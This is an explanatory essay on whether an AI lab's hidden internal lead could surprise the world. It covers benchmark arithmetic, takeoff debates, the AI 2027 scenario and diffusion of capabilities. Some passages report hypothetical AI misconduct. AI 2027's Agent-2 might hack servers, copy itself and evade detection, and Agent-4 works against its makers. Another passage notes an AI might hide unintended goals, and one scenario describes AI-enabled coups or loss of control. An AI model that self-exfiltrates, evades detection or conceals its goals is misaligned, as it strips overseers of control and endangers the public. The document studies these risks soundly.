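# Private lead-time at a single AI lab: how a concealed capability gap could become a sudden change for the outside world

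## What a private lead is, and how it can look like a sudden jump

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies, known as labs, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models. A lab's staff can test its newest model, write code with it and do research with it for weeks or months while the public still uses an older one. During that time the lab has a private lead, meaning that it can do things with AI that outsiders cannot, and outsiders may not know this.

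Carmakers also drive next year's model before their customers do, but a private lead in AI causes more concern because an AI model can help build its successor. If an unreleased model speeds up the lab's own research, the lab's lead could grow without outsiders seeing it, and they might experience the result as one abrupt change. Researchers disagree about how likely that is. Much of the disagreement is about how labs release models and how people measure the gap between labs.

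### From training to release

The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023, describes two stages of training. The developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a very large body of internet text, then adjusts it with further data to give answers that human raters prefer. Since 2024 labs have put much more effort into this later training, which has produced "reasoning models" that work through a problem at length before answering.

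At that point the lab has a model but not yet a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat interface, web access, content processing and other software. Customers have to wait for the system, but the lab's own researchers can use the model before it is finished, often in a different version from the one customers will get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can run code on company servers, while outside customers get metered access through a fixed interface. So even on the day of release, a lab's staff may be able to do more with a model than the public can.

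Internal deployment means the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company releases it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the evaluation company Apollo Research, limits the term to systems that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) objects that this definition leaves out public models that also do sensitive work inside the lab, such as AI research or generating training data. It reserves the term "unreleased models" for those that only the developer can use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that such exclusive use can be temporary or last for a system's whole lifetime.

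Labs often release a model to chosen customers before releasing it generally. This stage can be very short. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it promised in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement to give some organisations access that day and all paying users access over the following days. Limited release can also be a standing arrangement. PYMNTS reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, that OpenAI was offering its GPT-6 Cyber model only to approved security customers. Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two versions, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Every paying subscriber can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedicine must apply for Claude Mythos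 5.2. Public deployment means release to anyone who wants to use the model, so Fable counts and Mythos does not. In a case like this, the public has the same capabilities as the approved customers on most tasks, but weaker ones on a few dangerous tasks.

### Why a lab may wait

Safety testing is the reason labs give most readily for delaying a release, and GPT-4 is the standard historical example. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and that month began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to look for flaws and dangerous abilities. It released the model on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*), about seven months after training ended. OpenAI (2023) says it spent six months making the model safer. When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, it ran on an older model, so its first users were trying something OpenAI had already surpassed.

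The GPT-4 that OpenAI had in August was not quite the model it released in March. OpenAI distinguishes "GPT-4-early", which it had tuned only to follow instructions, from "GPT-4-launch", which it had also trained to be helpful and harmless. It was still running adversarial tests on the launch version four days before release. This case shows that a lab can keep a much stronger model private for more than half a year, but it can't be used to estimate how long labs wait in 2026.

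A lab may also keep a model private because it is expensive to run. In June 2026, Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5, twice the price of its previous flagship, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more performance*. A model that few customers would pay for may still be worth running for a few hundred researchers. Chips are also scarce, and a chip that is serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time.

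Labs may also keep a model private to stop rivals from copying its abilities. Rivals can catch up cheaply with a public model through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected labs to hold back their largest models for this reason as well as for cost, and to distil them into cheaper models for sale. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, ten expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on which version it sold. The sample is small, and these answers are guesses about the future. Stix and colleagues also expect competition to discourage sharing, because the more a model helps its owner's research, the less the owner gains by sharing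 it.

A lab can also keep a model's existence secret. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, criticised this practice in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) because the public then bears risks without knowing about them. METR conceded that secrecy gives some protection against theft.

### One lab against its rivals, and labs against the public

The internal-public gap is the difference, in capability or in months, between the best model a lab uses itself and the best model the public can use. The lead over rivals is the difference between a lab's best model and its closest rival's best model, counting unreleased models on both sides. The two are easy to confuse, because a lab with a powerful secret model can seem to be ahead even when a rival has an unreleased model that is just as capable.

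Suppose four labs each have a model eight months ahead of anything on sale, and the four models are equally good. The gap between internal and public models is then large, but no lab leads the others. The real situation is at least somewhat similar. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to the strongest in-house models at four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Several companies therefore had such models at the same time, though this doesn't show how the models compared.

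A lab can also lead its rivals with a model that is already public. Anyone willing to pay could use GPT-4 once it was on sale. It scores 126.2 on a combined benchmark kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The first model from another company to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, at 126.5, on 29 February 2024, which gave GPT-4 a public lead of eleven and a half months. This comparison covers only released models. Anthropic had Claude 3 Opus before selling it, and OpenAI was working on successors to GPT-4, so the true lead may have been shorter or longer.

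The public can experience a sudden jump if there is a large gap between the capabilities a company has internally and those it has released. For the jump to leave that company alone in front, it must also have a large lead over its rivals.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Months are an awkward unit for measuring a lead when the speed of progress changes, so much of the debate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score from Epoch AI. The index combines scores from 41 benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, because any single one goes out of date as models reach the top marks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Many models have taken several of the same tests, and comparing their results shows which tests are harder. A statistical fit then gives each model one capability number, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope (how sharply scores rise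 as models improve). Good results on hard tests raise a model's number most.

The scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Those models came out in June 2024 and August 2025, so the industry once took a little over 13 months to gain 20 points. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

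The index has weaknesses. Labs can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, a specialised model may score low despite being excellent in its field, and old scores shift a little whenever new results come in. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, so a difference of two or three points between any two models means little. Anthropic keeps its own version, AECI, whose scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

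Trends are more reliable than single scores. Epoch AI found that the best available score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards (90% interval 13 to 18). Its newer analysis, on data from September 2026, found a rise of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so 15 points a year is a reasonable round figure.

### The arithmetic of an apparent jump

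If a lab's best model improves by a steady 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month, and the lab releases everything four months after it is ready, the public is always 5 points behind. Outsiders would see nothing odd, because with a constant delay, released models also improve by 15 points a year.

Suppose the lab now releases its best model, so that the public has everything the lab has. The lab then doubles its pace to 30 points a year and releases nothing for eight months. At 2.5 points a month it gains 20 points, and the public gets all of them on the day of the next release. At the old pace, 20 points would have taken 16 months.

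The size of the jump at release is the lab's pace multiplied by the delay. Measured in months of progress at the old pace, the jump is the delay multiplied by the ratio of the new pace to the old: 8 × (30 ÷ 15) = 16 months. Doubling either the pace or the delay doubles the jump, and doubling both quadruples it.

| Lab's pace (points a year) | Time without a release | Points released at once | Months of progress at the old pace |
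|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 months | 5 | 4 |
| 15 | 8 months | 10 | 8 |
| 30 | 4 months | 10 | 8 |
| 30 | 8 months | 20 | 16 |

If the lab still had its usual 5 points in reserve when it stopped releasing, the jump would be 25 points, or 20 months.

A 20-point jump would be far larger than any recent one. In Epoch AI's table, from September 2024 to June 2026, each new record beat the last by about 2 points on average and never by much more than 6. GPT-4 stood only about 7 points above GPT-3.5, the best public model of the year before, though the scores for that period are very uncertain. If the rough link to METR's time horizon held, 20 points would be four doublings, so the public would go overnight to a model that handles tasks 16 times as long. An employee of the lab would have seen no jump, only a steady improvement of 2.5 points a month.

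The doubled pace is plausible. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. These multiples do not translate directly into index points, but if they did, the 20-point jump would be 13 points at 1.3 times and 30 points at 3 times.

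The jump is also less surprising than it looks. Anyone who had extended the old trend would have expected 10 points in eight months, so half of the 20 is ordinary progress released late. The calculation also assumes that the best public score did not improve during that time. If equally good rivals had kept releasing models at the old pace without delay, they would have raised that score by 10 points, and the secretive lab would beat it by 10.

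On the day of release, a follower still at the public level would be 20 points behind. This gap is the leader's progress lead, which is how much more it has achieved, measured in ideas, benchmark points or months of progress at an earlier pace. The clock-time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. Here it is 16 months if the follower continues at 15 points a year, but only eight if it also speeds up to 30. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same lead is growing because they are using different measures.

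The dispute is mostly about the assumptions behind the arithmetic, which the arithmetic itself cannot justify. One question is whether the lead would grow. That depends on compounding, in which a better model speeds the research that produces the next one. Evidence on AI R&D acceleration, the factor by which AI progress is faster than an earlier baseline, bears on this, although the factor alone does not show how much of the speed-up is due to AI. A second question is whether the lead would stay hidden for eight months, from competitors and governments as well as from the public. A third is whether it would stay exclusive. Capabilities spread from their first developer to others, a process called diffusion, by many routes, including distillation and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The last question is whether the lead would matter outside the lab. The most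 alarming possibility is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough that its holder could overpower everyone else if it chose to, but 20 points on an index of benchmarks could fall far short of that.

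## The case that one lab's hidden lead could grow and surprise the world

In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build an even better one, starting a runaway process that Good called an "intelligence explosion". The argument leaves open whether this would happen across a whole industry or inside a single project. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated that question at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008.

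### One project pulls away

Yudkowsky expected the intelligence explosion to be fast and local, with one AI becoming far more capable than anything else in the world within weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He argued that people have always improved their tools and methods, but with brains that have hardly changed. An AI that redesigns itself also gets better at redesigning, so each gain can make the next one easier to find.

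Yudkowsky compared this with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built by stacking uranium and graphite layer by layer. As long as each splitting atom causes, on average, less than one other to split, the reaction dies out. A few more layers raise the average slightly above one, and the reaction grows exponentially. An AI might likewise improve itself for years with little result, then cross the point at which each improvement leads to more than one further improvement. Outsiders who judged by its earlier progress would not expect this. Yudkowsky also thought rivals would gain little from the leader's discoveries, because AIs with different designs could not easily exchange skills. Hanson expected improvements to spread between projects, as they do elsewhere in the economy.

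In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom judged whether one project would end up alone in front by comparing the lag between the leading project and the next with the length of the "takeoff", the time AI takes to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the lag is six months and takeoff lasts six weeks, the leader finishes more than four months before its rival starts. If takeoff instead lasts six years, the rival starts when the leader is only a twelfth of the way through, and several projects may go through it together. Bostrom thought that a takeoff of days or less would probably leave one project alone in front, that one of decades probably would not, and that one of months or years could go either way.

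The lag can also change during takeoff. Bostrom wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

An AI system's rate of improvement can be expressed as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the AI supplies much of the effort itself, each improvement increases optimisation power. The leader speeds up, while a follower with a weaker AI continues at roughly its old pace. Unless recalcitrance rises just as quickly, the leader pulls further ahead.

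People who make this case today mostly expect a takeoff of months or years, not hours. That gives rivals more time, so the argument now depends more on what a lab does with its model.

### From a research model to a widening gap

The scenario starts when a lab trains a model that is good at AI research. Stix and colleagues think labs have a strong reason to want one, because AI researchers are their scarcest and most valuable staff. They imagine a lab going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. This would produce a lead only if current training methods can create such a model and one lab does so clearly before the others.

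The lab's staff use the model first, as they do today, but it can do large-scale research only if the lab diverts enough chips from serving customers.

Research then speeds up if a shortage of skilled labour is what limits it. If the lab's researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish on scarce chips, millions of additional researchers would have to wait too. Stix and colleagues roughly estimate the effect of a speed-up. Algorithms have been getting about three times more efficient each year, so a year later a lab needs only a third of the computing power to train an equally good model. They suppose that AI help raises this to nine times a year. Since 3 × 3 = 9, the lab would make two ordinary years of progress in one. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but by the measure used in most of this debate it is a doubling, since a tripling would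 make algorithms 27 times more efficient in a year.

Faster research produces a better model, the lab uses that model to help build the next one, and the cycle repeats. But ideas usually get harder to find as a field advances. If each new model adds enough research ability to make up for that, progress keeps accelerating even if the lab adds no chips, a possibility known as a software-only singularity. Otherwise, the lab gets a burst of fast progress that fades.

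Meanwhile the lab has even less reason to sell access. Stix and colleagues think this is especially true if the first lab to build human-level AI can take most of the market. The company Safe Superintelligence intends its only product to be a safe superintelligence, so it will probably never sell the models that come before. A lab that buys its chips with customers' money could do the same only if it had investors who would pay for research without much revenue, or a weaker model that sold well enough.

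Stix and colleagues found only scattered evidence that labs hold models back for long. Besides GPT-4, they mention Voice Engine, a speech generator that OpenAI kept in-house for more than a year. They also cite an Anthropic employee's statement that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. None of these models could do much AI research, so the examples are evidence that labs delay releases, but not that a hidden lead compounds.

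The gap widens only if rivals cannot speed up to match, which means they have no comparable research model and cannot buy, steal or rediscover the leader's. A commenter on the forum post *speculating on secret intelligence explosions* doubted the idea because it seemed to need a discontinuous jump in ability and to underrate the competition. The case needs only steady acceleration and late releases, but the objection about competition is more serious, because if several labs have equally good research models, they all speed up together and none pulls away.

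Finally, the world learns of the lead when the lab chooses to disclose it, or when a leak, a theft or a rival's release forces it to. The lead stays hidden until then only if everyone who knows about it keeps quiet and no law requires disclosure. Some labs say they would accept such a law, and OpenAI has called for a requirement that companies, including OpenAI, publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI.

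### The worked story of *AI 2027*

The best-known version of this argument is *AI 2027*, a quantitative fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, the forecaster Eli Lifland and their co-authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind.

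*AI 2027* uses a multiplier to describe how much AI speeds up OpenBrain's work on algorithms. At 1.5, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. *AI 2027* attributes about half of overall AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power, which AI does not speed up in the story. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress only about five times as fast. *AI 2027* also says that faster research reaches its limits sooner. If research at the ordinary pace would hit diminishing returns after five to ten years, research at 100 times that pace would hit them within about five weeks.

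| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best model | Multiplier | OpenBrain's best model on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Agent-1 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Agent-1 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | Agent-1 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | Agent-3-mini |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Agent-3-mini |

At first OpenBrain behaves much like a real lab. It uses Agent-1 in-house from late 2025 and releases it a few months later, when competitors have matched its older public model. In January 2027 it decides not to release Agent-2, giving as its reason that the model might be able to hack into other servers, copy itself there and evade detection. OpenBrain also wants to concentrate on its own research. The only people who know what Agent-2 can do are the team that built it, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US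 officials, and Chinese spies.

In the scenario, China steals Agent-2 in February. The thieves use an insider's credentials to copy it in fragments from about 25 servers in under two hours. Kokotajlo called a theft of this kind "quite plausible" in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, now has the same model as OpenBrain, but it can't keep up. By August it has 10% of the world's AI computing power to OpenBrain's 20%, and AI makes its work on algorithms 10 times faster, compared with 25 times at OpenBrain. DeepCent is only two months behind, but OpenBrain's lead grows every month by what would once have been 15 months of work on algorithms.

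OpenBrain's lead over its American rivals also grows in terms of algorithmic progress, though it stays about the same in calendar time. In July 2027 the rivals release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January, so they are about six months behind, in the middle of the range given at the start of the story. If each multiplier in the table holds until the next one, OpenBrain has made (2 × 3) + (3 × 4) + (1 × 10) = 28 months of algorithmic progress since January. That is about three times the nine months of progress that a six-month lag represented in early 2026, when the multiplier was 1.5.

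The public sees little of this until July, when OpenBrain responds to its rivals with Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3. Even the British government's AI testers had not been told. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with them before deployment, but it defined deployment as release outside the company. The public first hears of Agent-4 in October, when a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo with evidence that the model is working against its makers.

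Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the scenario's two endings. In one, OpenBrain races on and people lose control of AI. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and keeps control of AI, and power passes to a few dozen technology executives and US officials.

The story only partly fits the case of one lab with a secret, because Chinese spies know about Agent-2 from the start and DeepCent also has it for a time. OpenBrain stays ahead because it has more chips and keeps building better models. The shock in October comes from the gap between the capabilities inside OpenBrain and those the public knows about.

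### How the forecast has held up

Eli Lifland and his co-authors never thought 2027 was certain. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), he said that the story's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, and that they had accepted a less likely story in order to make it more detailed. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028, and other authors expected it later. One of them, Scott Alexander, suggested in Astral Codex Ten that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

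Their forecasts have since moved in both directions. In July 2025 they pushed back their median date for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace, and later raised that figure to 75%. In April 2026 Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). A lab reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program.

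By August, the AI Futures Project estimated that real events were moving at 70–90% of the story's pace. It had predicted that Chinese models would be six months behind in mid-2026, and the measured gap was about seven months. Two other predictions failed. China did not seem to have merged its AI projects, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had the level of security that OpenBrain has by that point in the story.

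The largest revision came in November, after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used that estimate to calculate that AI help was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without it, which is five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model's forecasts had given this result less than a 4% chance. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a lab would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In the story, OpenBrain has such an AI in August 2027.

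Others are less convinced. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the whole curve is too steep, arguing from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. By this measure, OpenAI fell further behind the story's curve between June and October 2026.

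No single forecast date deserves much trust when the dates move by years within a few months, and the latest ones depend heavily on one estimate for one company. The record so far also tests only the predictions about the speed of progress. In AI 2027, OpenBrain sells its best model within months until January 2027, and the long concealment and widening lead come only after that.

### Power and secrecy

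An intelligence explosion driven by better software would not need new data centres, which outsiders have so far been able to watch for, and Stix and colleagues conclude that a lab could go through such an explosion with no visible warning. With a workforce of AIs, the lab could then outcompete human businesses in almost any industry, and regulators might be too slow to respond. Its employees would have less power to object, because the lab would no longer need most of them.

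Stix and colleagues' most alarming example is a coup. Overthrowing a government has normally required many accomplices, any of whom could refuse or expose the plot. An executive and a few trusted researchers might need hardly anyone else if they alone controlled an AI that surpassed human experts at persuasion, hacking and military command. Power could also shift without a plot if governments came to depend on one company's AI for their most important decisions. Both scenarios are hypothetical, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they had no public evidence of what labs allow their internal systems to do. They also take some of their figures from *AI 2027*, so the two works are not independent evidence for an intelligence explosion.

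Kokotajlo argues that secrecy would be dangerous even if nobody at the lab meant harm. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, also from April 2025, he defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guesses that labs typically have a new capability for three to nine months before they announce it, and he expects them to hide AGI for longer because their leaders would worry about public anger, rivals racing harder and enemies who might shut the project down. He notes that the Manhattan Project was hidden from Congress partly for fear that it would lose its funding.

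Under such secrecy, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the most powerful AI in the world was trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to act on. Kokotajlo thinks they would most likely trust an AI with goals they hadn't intended, partly because such an AI might hide the problem. If the AI turned out to be trustworthy, the same few people would have unprecedented power over everyone else. He expects the lab to tell the White House about the AI, because a president who already knew would see a whistleblower as a traitor.

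Kokotajlo used to think that openness would set off a race that the most reckless developer would win. He now believes that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that even well-meaning winners would be tempted to abuse their power. He also expects the Chinese government to find out whatever the lab does, just as the Soviet Union learned about the atomic bomb while Congress did not, so secrecy would mainly shut out the people who could check the lab's work. Though he is less sure of his proposals than of the danger, he wants labs to publish what their best internal models can do and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access, without letting terrorists obtain the models.

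He also concedes that a lab may not be able to train AGI in secret. If the best training method were learning from millions of conversations with customers, the model would have to be in public use while it improved, and the lab would have much less to hide.

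## The case that leads leak away and rivals keep up

Robin Hanson opened the 2008 debate, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose plan is close to that of an AI lab with a private lead. UberTool would keep its best tools to itself and use them to build better ones until its costs were so low that it could suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

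### Many small insights

The nearest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. The team was years ahead of everyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools never seemed to make it radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson thought this was because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. A company that hides its tools cuts itself off from most of that community.

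Hanson also listed conditions that affect the size of the best competitor's lead. The lead tends to be large if earlier wins make later ones easier, if competitors have very unequal resources, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to shrink when information leaks and competitors share standards that help them use what leaks. He thought the gains from farming and industry had spread more evenly than those from earlier upheavals in the history of life, mainly because information had begun to leak much more easily.

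Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky came down to how AI improves. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small parts that developers can add or share. He argued that if AI improves mostly by gaining content, the whole industry might grow very quickly, but one project could hardly get far ahead of the rest. To do so, it would need many powerful architectural insights that nobody else had. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million (2²⁰), and Hanson thought even that would be far too little for the takeover Yudkowsky described. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

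Later events favour Hanson on sharing. Labs have built their language models on a common published architecture, and distillation transfers skills from one company's model to another's, whereas Yudkowsky expected AIs with different designs to have trouble exchanging skills. Hanson was less accurate about how people would build AI. He called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence, but language models have advanced a great deal by roughly that method. In his defence, the text they learn from is a huge store of human knowledge, which he said an AI would have to inherit somehow.

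Hanson's 1% was also an estimate for something more extreme than a private lead. A frontier lab starts out far from powerless, and it may have the unequal resources and cumulative advantage that Hanson listed as widening the gap. If it had AI equal to millions of researchers, it could perhaps produce many of the small insights that UberTool would have needed from outside, though it would still be short of outside users.

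### A slightly worse version comes first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took Hanson's side in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He expected a takeoff he called "slow", though it would be very fast by ordinary standards. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives Christiano's forecast that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy now grows by about 3%. Growth that fast hasn't happened yet, so the forecast remains untested.

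Christiano starts by observing that a somewhat worse version of a machine is usually easier to build than the machine itself. So before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will have one that is merely very powerful. He added that the worse version would have almost as large an effect on the economy and on military power. The first lab to cross any threshold will therefore do so in a world that slightly weaker AI has already transformed, and its competitors will have some of that AI.

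Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* reconstructs why this would stop the leader from taking over. The runners-up have AI nearly as good as the leader's, so they can defend themselves fairly well. They also soon reach the level the leader had when the contest began, although the leader has advanced by then. The argument depends heavily on the rivals having similar AI. *Soft-hard takeoff* suggests that if an AI capable of improving itself appeared in a world with nothing similar, even Christiano would probably expect one winner. Kokotajlo (2019), describing the same outlook, added that the weaker projects would form coalitions against the leader.

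The argument is about which systems exist, released or not, so it applies much more to a lab's lead over rivals than to the gap between its internal and public systems.

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 with a line-by-line commentary on the essay. He accepted that there is nearly always a precursor, but argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology may not have even 10% of the impact. He wrote that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their aeroplane, but these were not machines that flew 80% slower, and that an almost-critical nuclear reactor existed about an hour before the first critical one. His main example was the chimpanzee, which has most of the human brain's machinery but has built no technological civilisation.

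Christiano had already argued, in response to the point about chimpanzees, that evolution did not select them for skill at technology, so an almost-human animal would not necessarily be good at it. He argued that AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make useful systems and will therefore make the almost-as-good ones useful too. Yudkowsky thought this argument assumed smooth progress by default instead of relying on evidence. He thought the step from chimpanzee to human showed that a small change in design can greatly increase general ability.

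Christiano seems to have the stronger argument for current AI models, since companies have found customers for each generation. But his conclusion also requires the runner-up's lag to be short relative to the length of the takeoff, which is the comparison Bostrom makes. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### What it costs to hide a model

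Even a lab that could keep its best model secret might not be able to afford to. Training a frontier model costs an enormous amount, and the policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says the developer earns back much of the money in the few months after release. Competitors then bring out something as good, and profit margins fall. Every week of delay uses up part of that short period. Ball was objecting to government limits on who may use new models, but a lab that delays a release by choice faces the same loss.

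Suppose rivals will match a model six months after its developer finishes it. A lab that releases it immediately can sell the best model on the market for six months. If it waits four months, it has two left, and if it waits eight, it never sells the best model. With less revenue, it can buy fewer chips, while a rival that did sell its model can buy more. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how, in mid-2026, AI agents that write code were both earning the labs' money and speeding up their research. This linked sales and research especially closely, so the model a lab would most like to hoard was also the one customers would pay most for.

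According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #190*, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $1.3 billion a week. Not all of it depends on having the newest model on sale, but Mowshowitz noted later in October that the company's growth had picked up again after it released Claude Opus 5.5.

The argument doesn't apply to a lab if somebody else pays for its chips. Investors fund Safe Superintelligence although it has no product, and Google and Meta can pay for AI research out of their advertising income. Anthropic is a more useful test because it depends on selling AI. Zvi's *AI #166* reported that in April 2026 Anthropic was letting only about 50 companies use Claude Mythos, its strongest model, and selling weaker models to everyone else. During those months, OpenAI caught up with the best model Anthropic sold to the public. Anthropic evidently survived the restriction,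 so a lab with good second-best products can hold back its best one for a while.

Borrowing could extend that time. In October Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and arranged a $63 billion debt deal for Google's AI chips, as Zvi reported in *AI #192*. The debt is nearly four times its revenue for the previous quarter. But by then anyone could pay to use Claude Fable, so the lenders were financing a company with large and growing sales. They might not have lent as much against a model that nobody could buy. Ball makes a similar point about data centres, which investors are building on the assumption that AI companies can sell to nearly the whole world.

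The commercial argument depends on rivals catching up within months, which is part of what it is meant to help prove. If a lab were far ahead, its second-best model might still be the best on the market, and it would lose little revenue by hiding its best one. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is in this position when it keeps selling Agent-1 while using Agent-2 and Agent-3 internally. Commercial pressure can therefore stop a small lead from becoming large, but it would do much less to end an existing large lead.

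### How knowledge gets out

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), by the law professors Arbel and Tokson, argues that a leader often helps its competitors advance. The paper is about the United States and China, but most of its examples involve individual companies. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. The Chinese company DeepSeek built some of its models on Meta's open-weight Llama, and Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had done so well. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

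The most important example for this view is o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI said little about how it worked. Researchers had long suspected that letting a model work longer on each answer would make it more capable, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whether this would work at scale. The release showed that it did, so competitors shifted their efforts to the method. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

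This is good evidence that a lead shrinks after a release, but much weaker evidence about a lead that stays private. Before a release, outsiders cannot query the model to distil it, download its weights to build on them, or learn from what the release reveals. Rivals can then catch up only through departing employees, gossip, theft or independent discovery. Arbel and Tokson expect theft, because labs keep their models in networked data centres that are easier to break into than a government's nuclear facilities, and they note that at least one major AI company has already suffered a breach.

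Critics of *AI 2027* have mostly pointed to employees as the way a lead would leak. One objected that the scenario merges several closely matched companies into a single OpenBrain and then puts everyone else at least three months behind. The critic argued that researchers change jobs and talk at parties, and that non-disclosure agreements have limited effect. A member of the scenario's team conceded that the race was closer than expected, but still thought one company might be a couple of months ahead in a few years.

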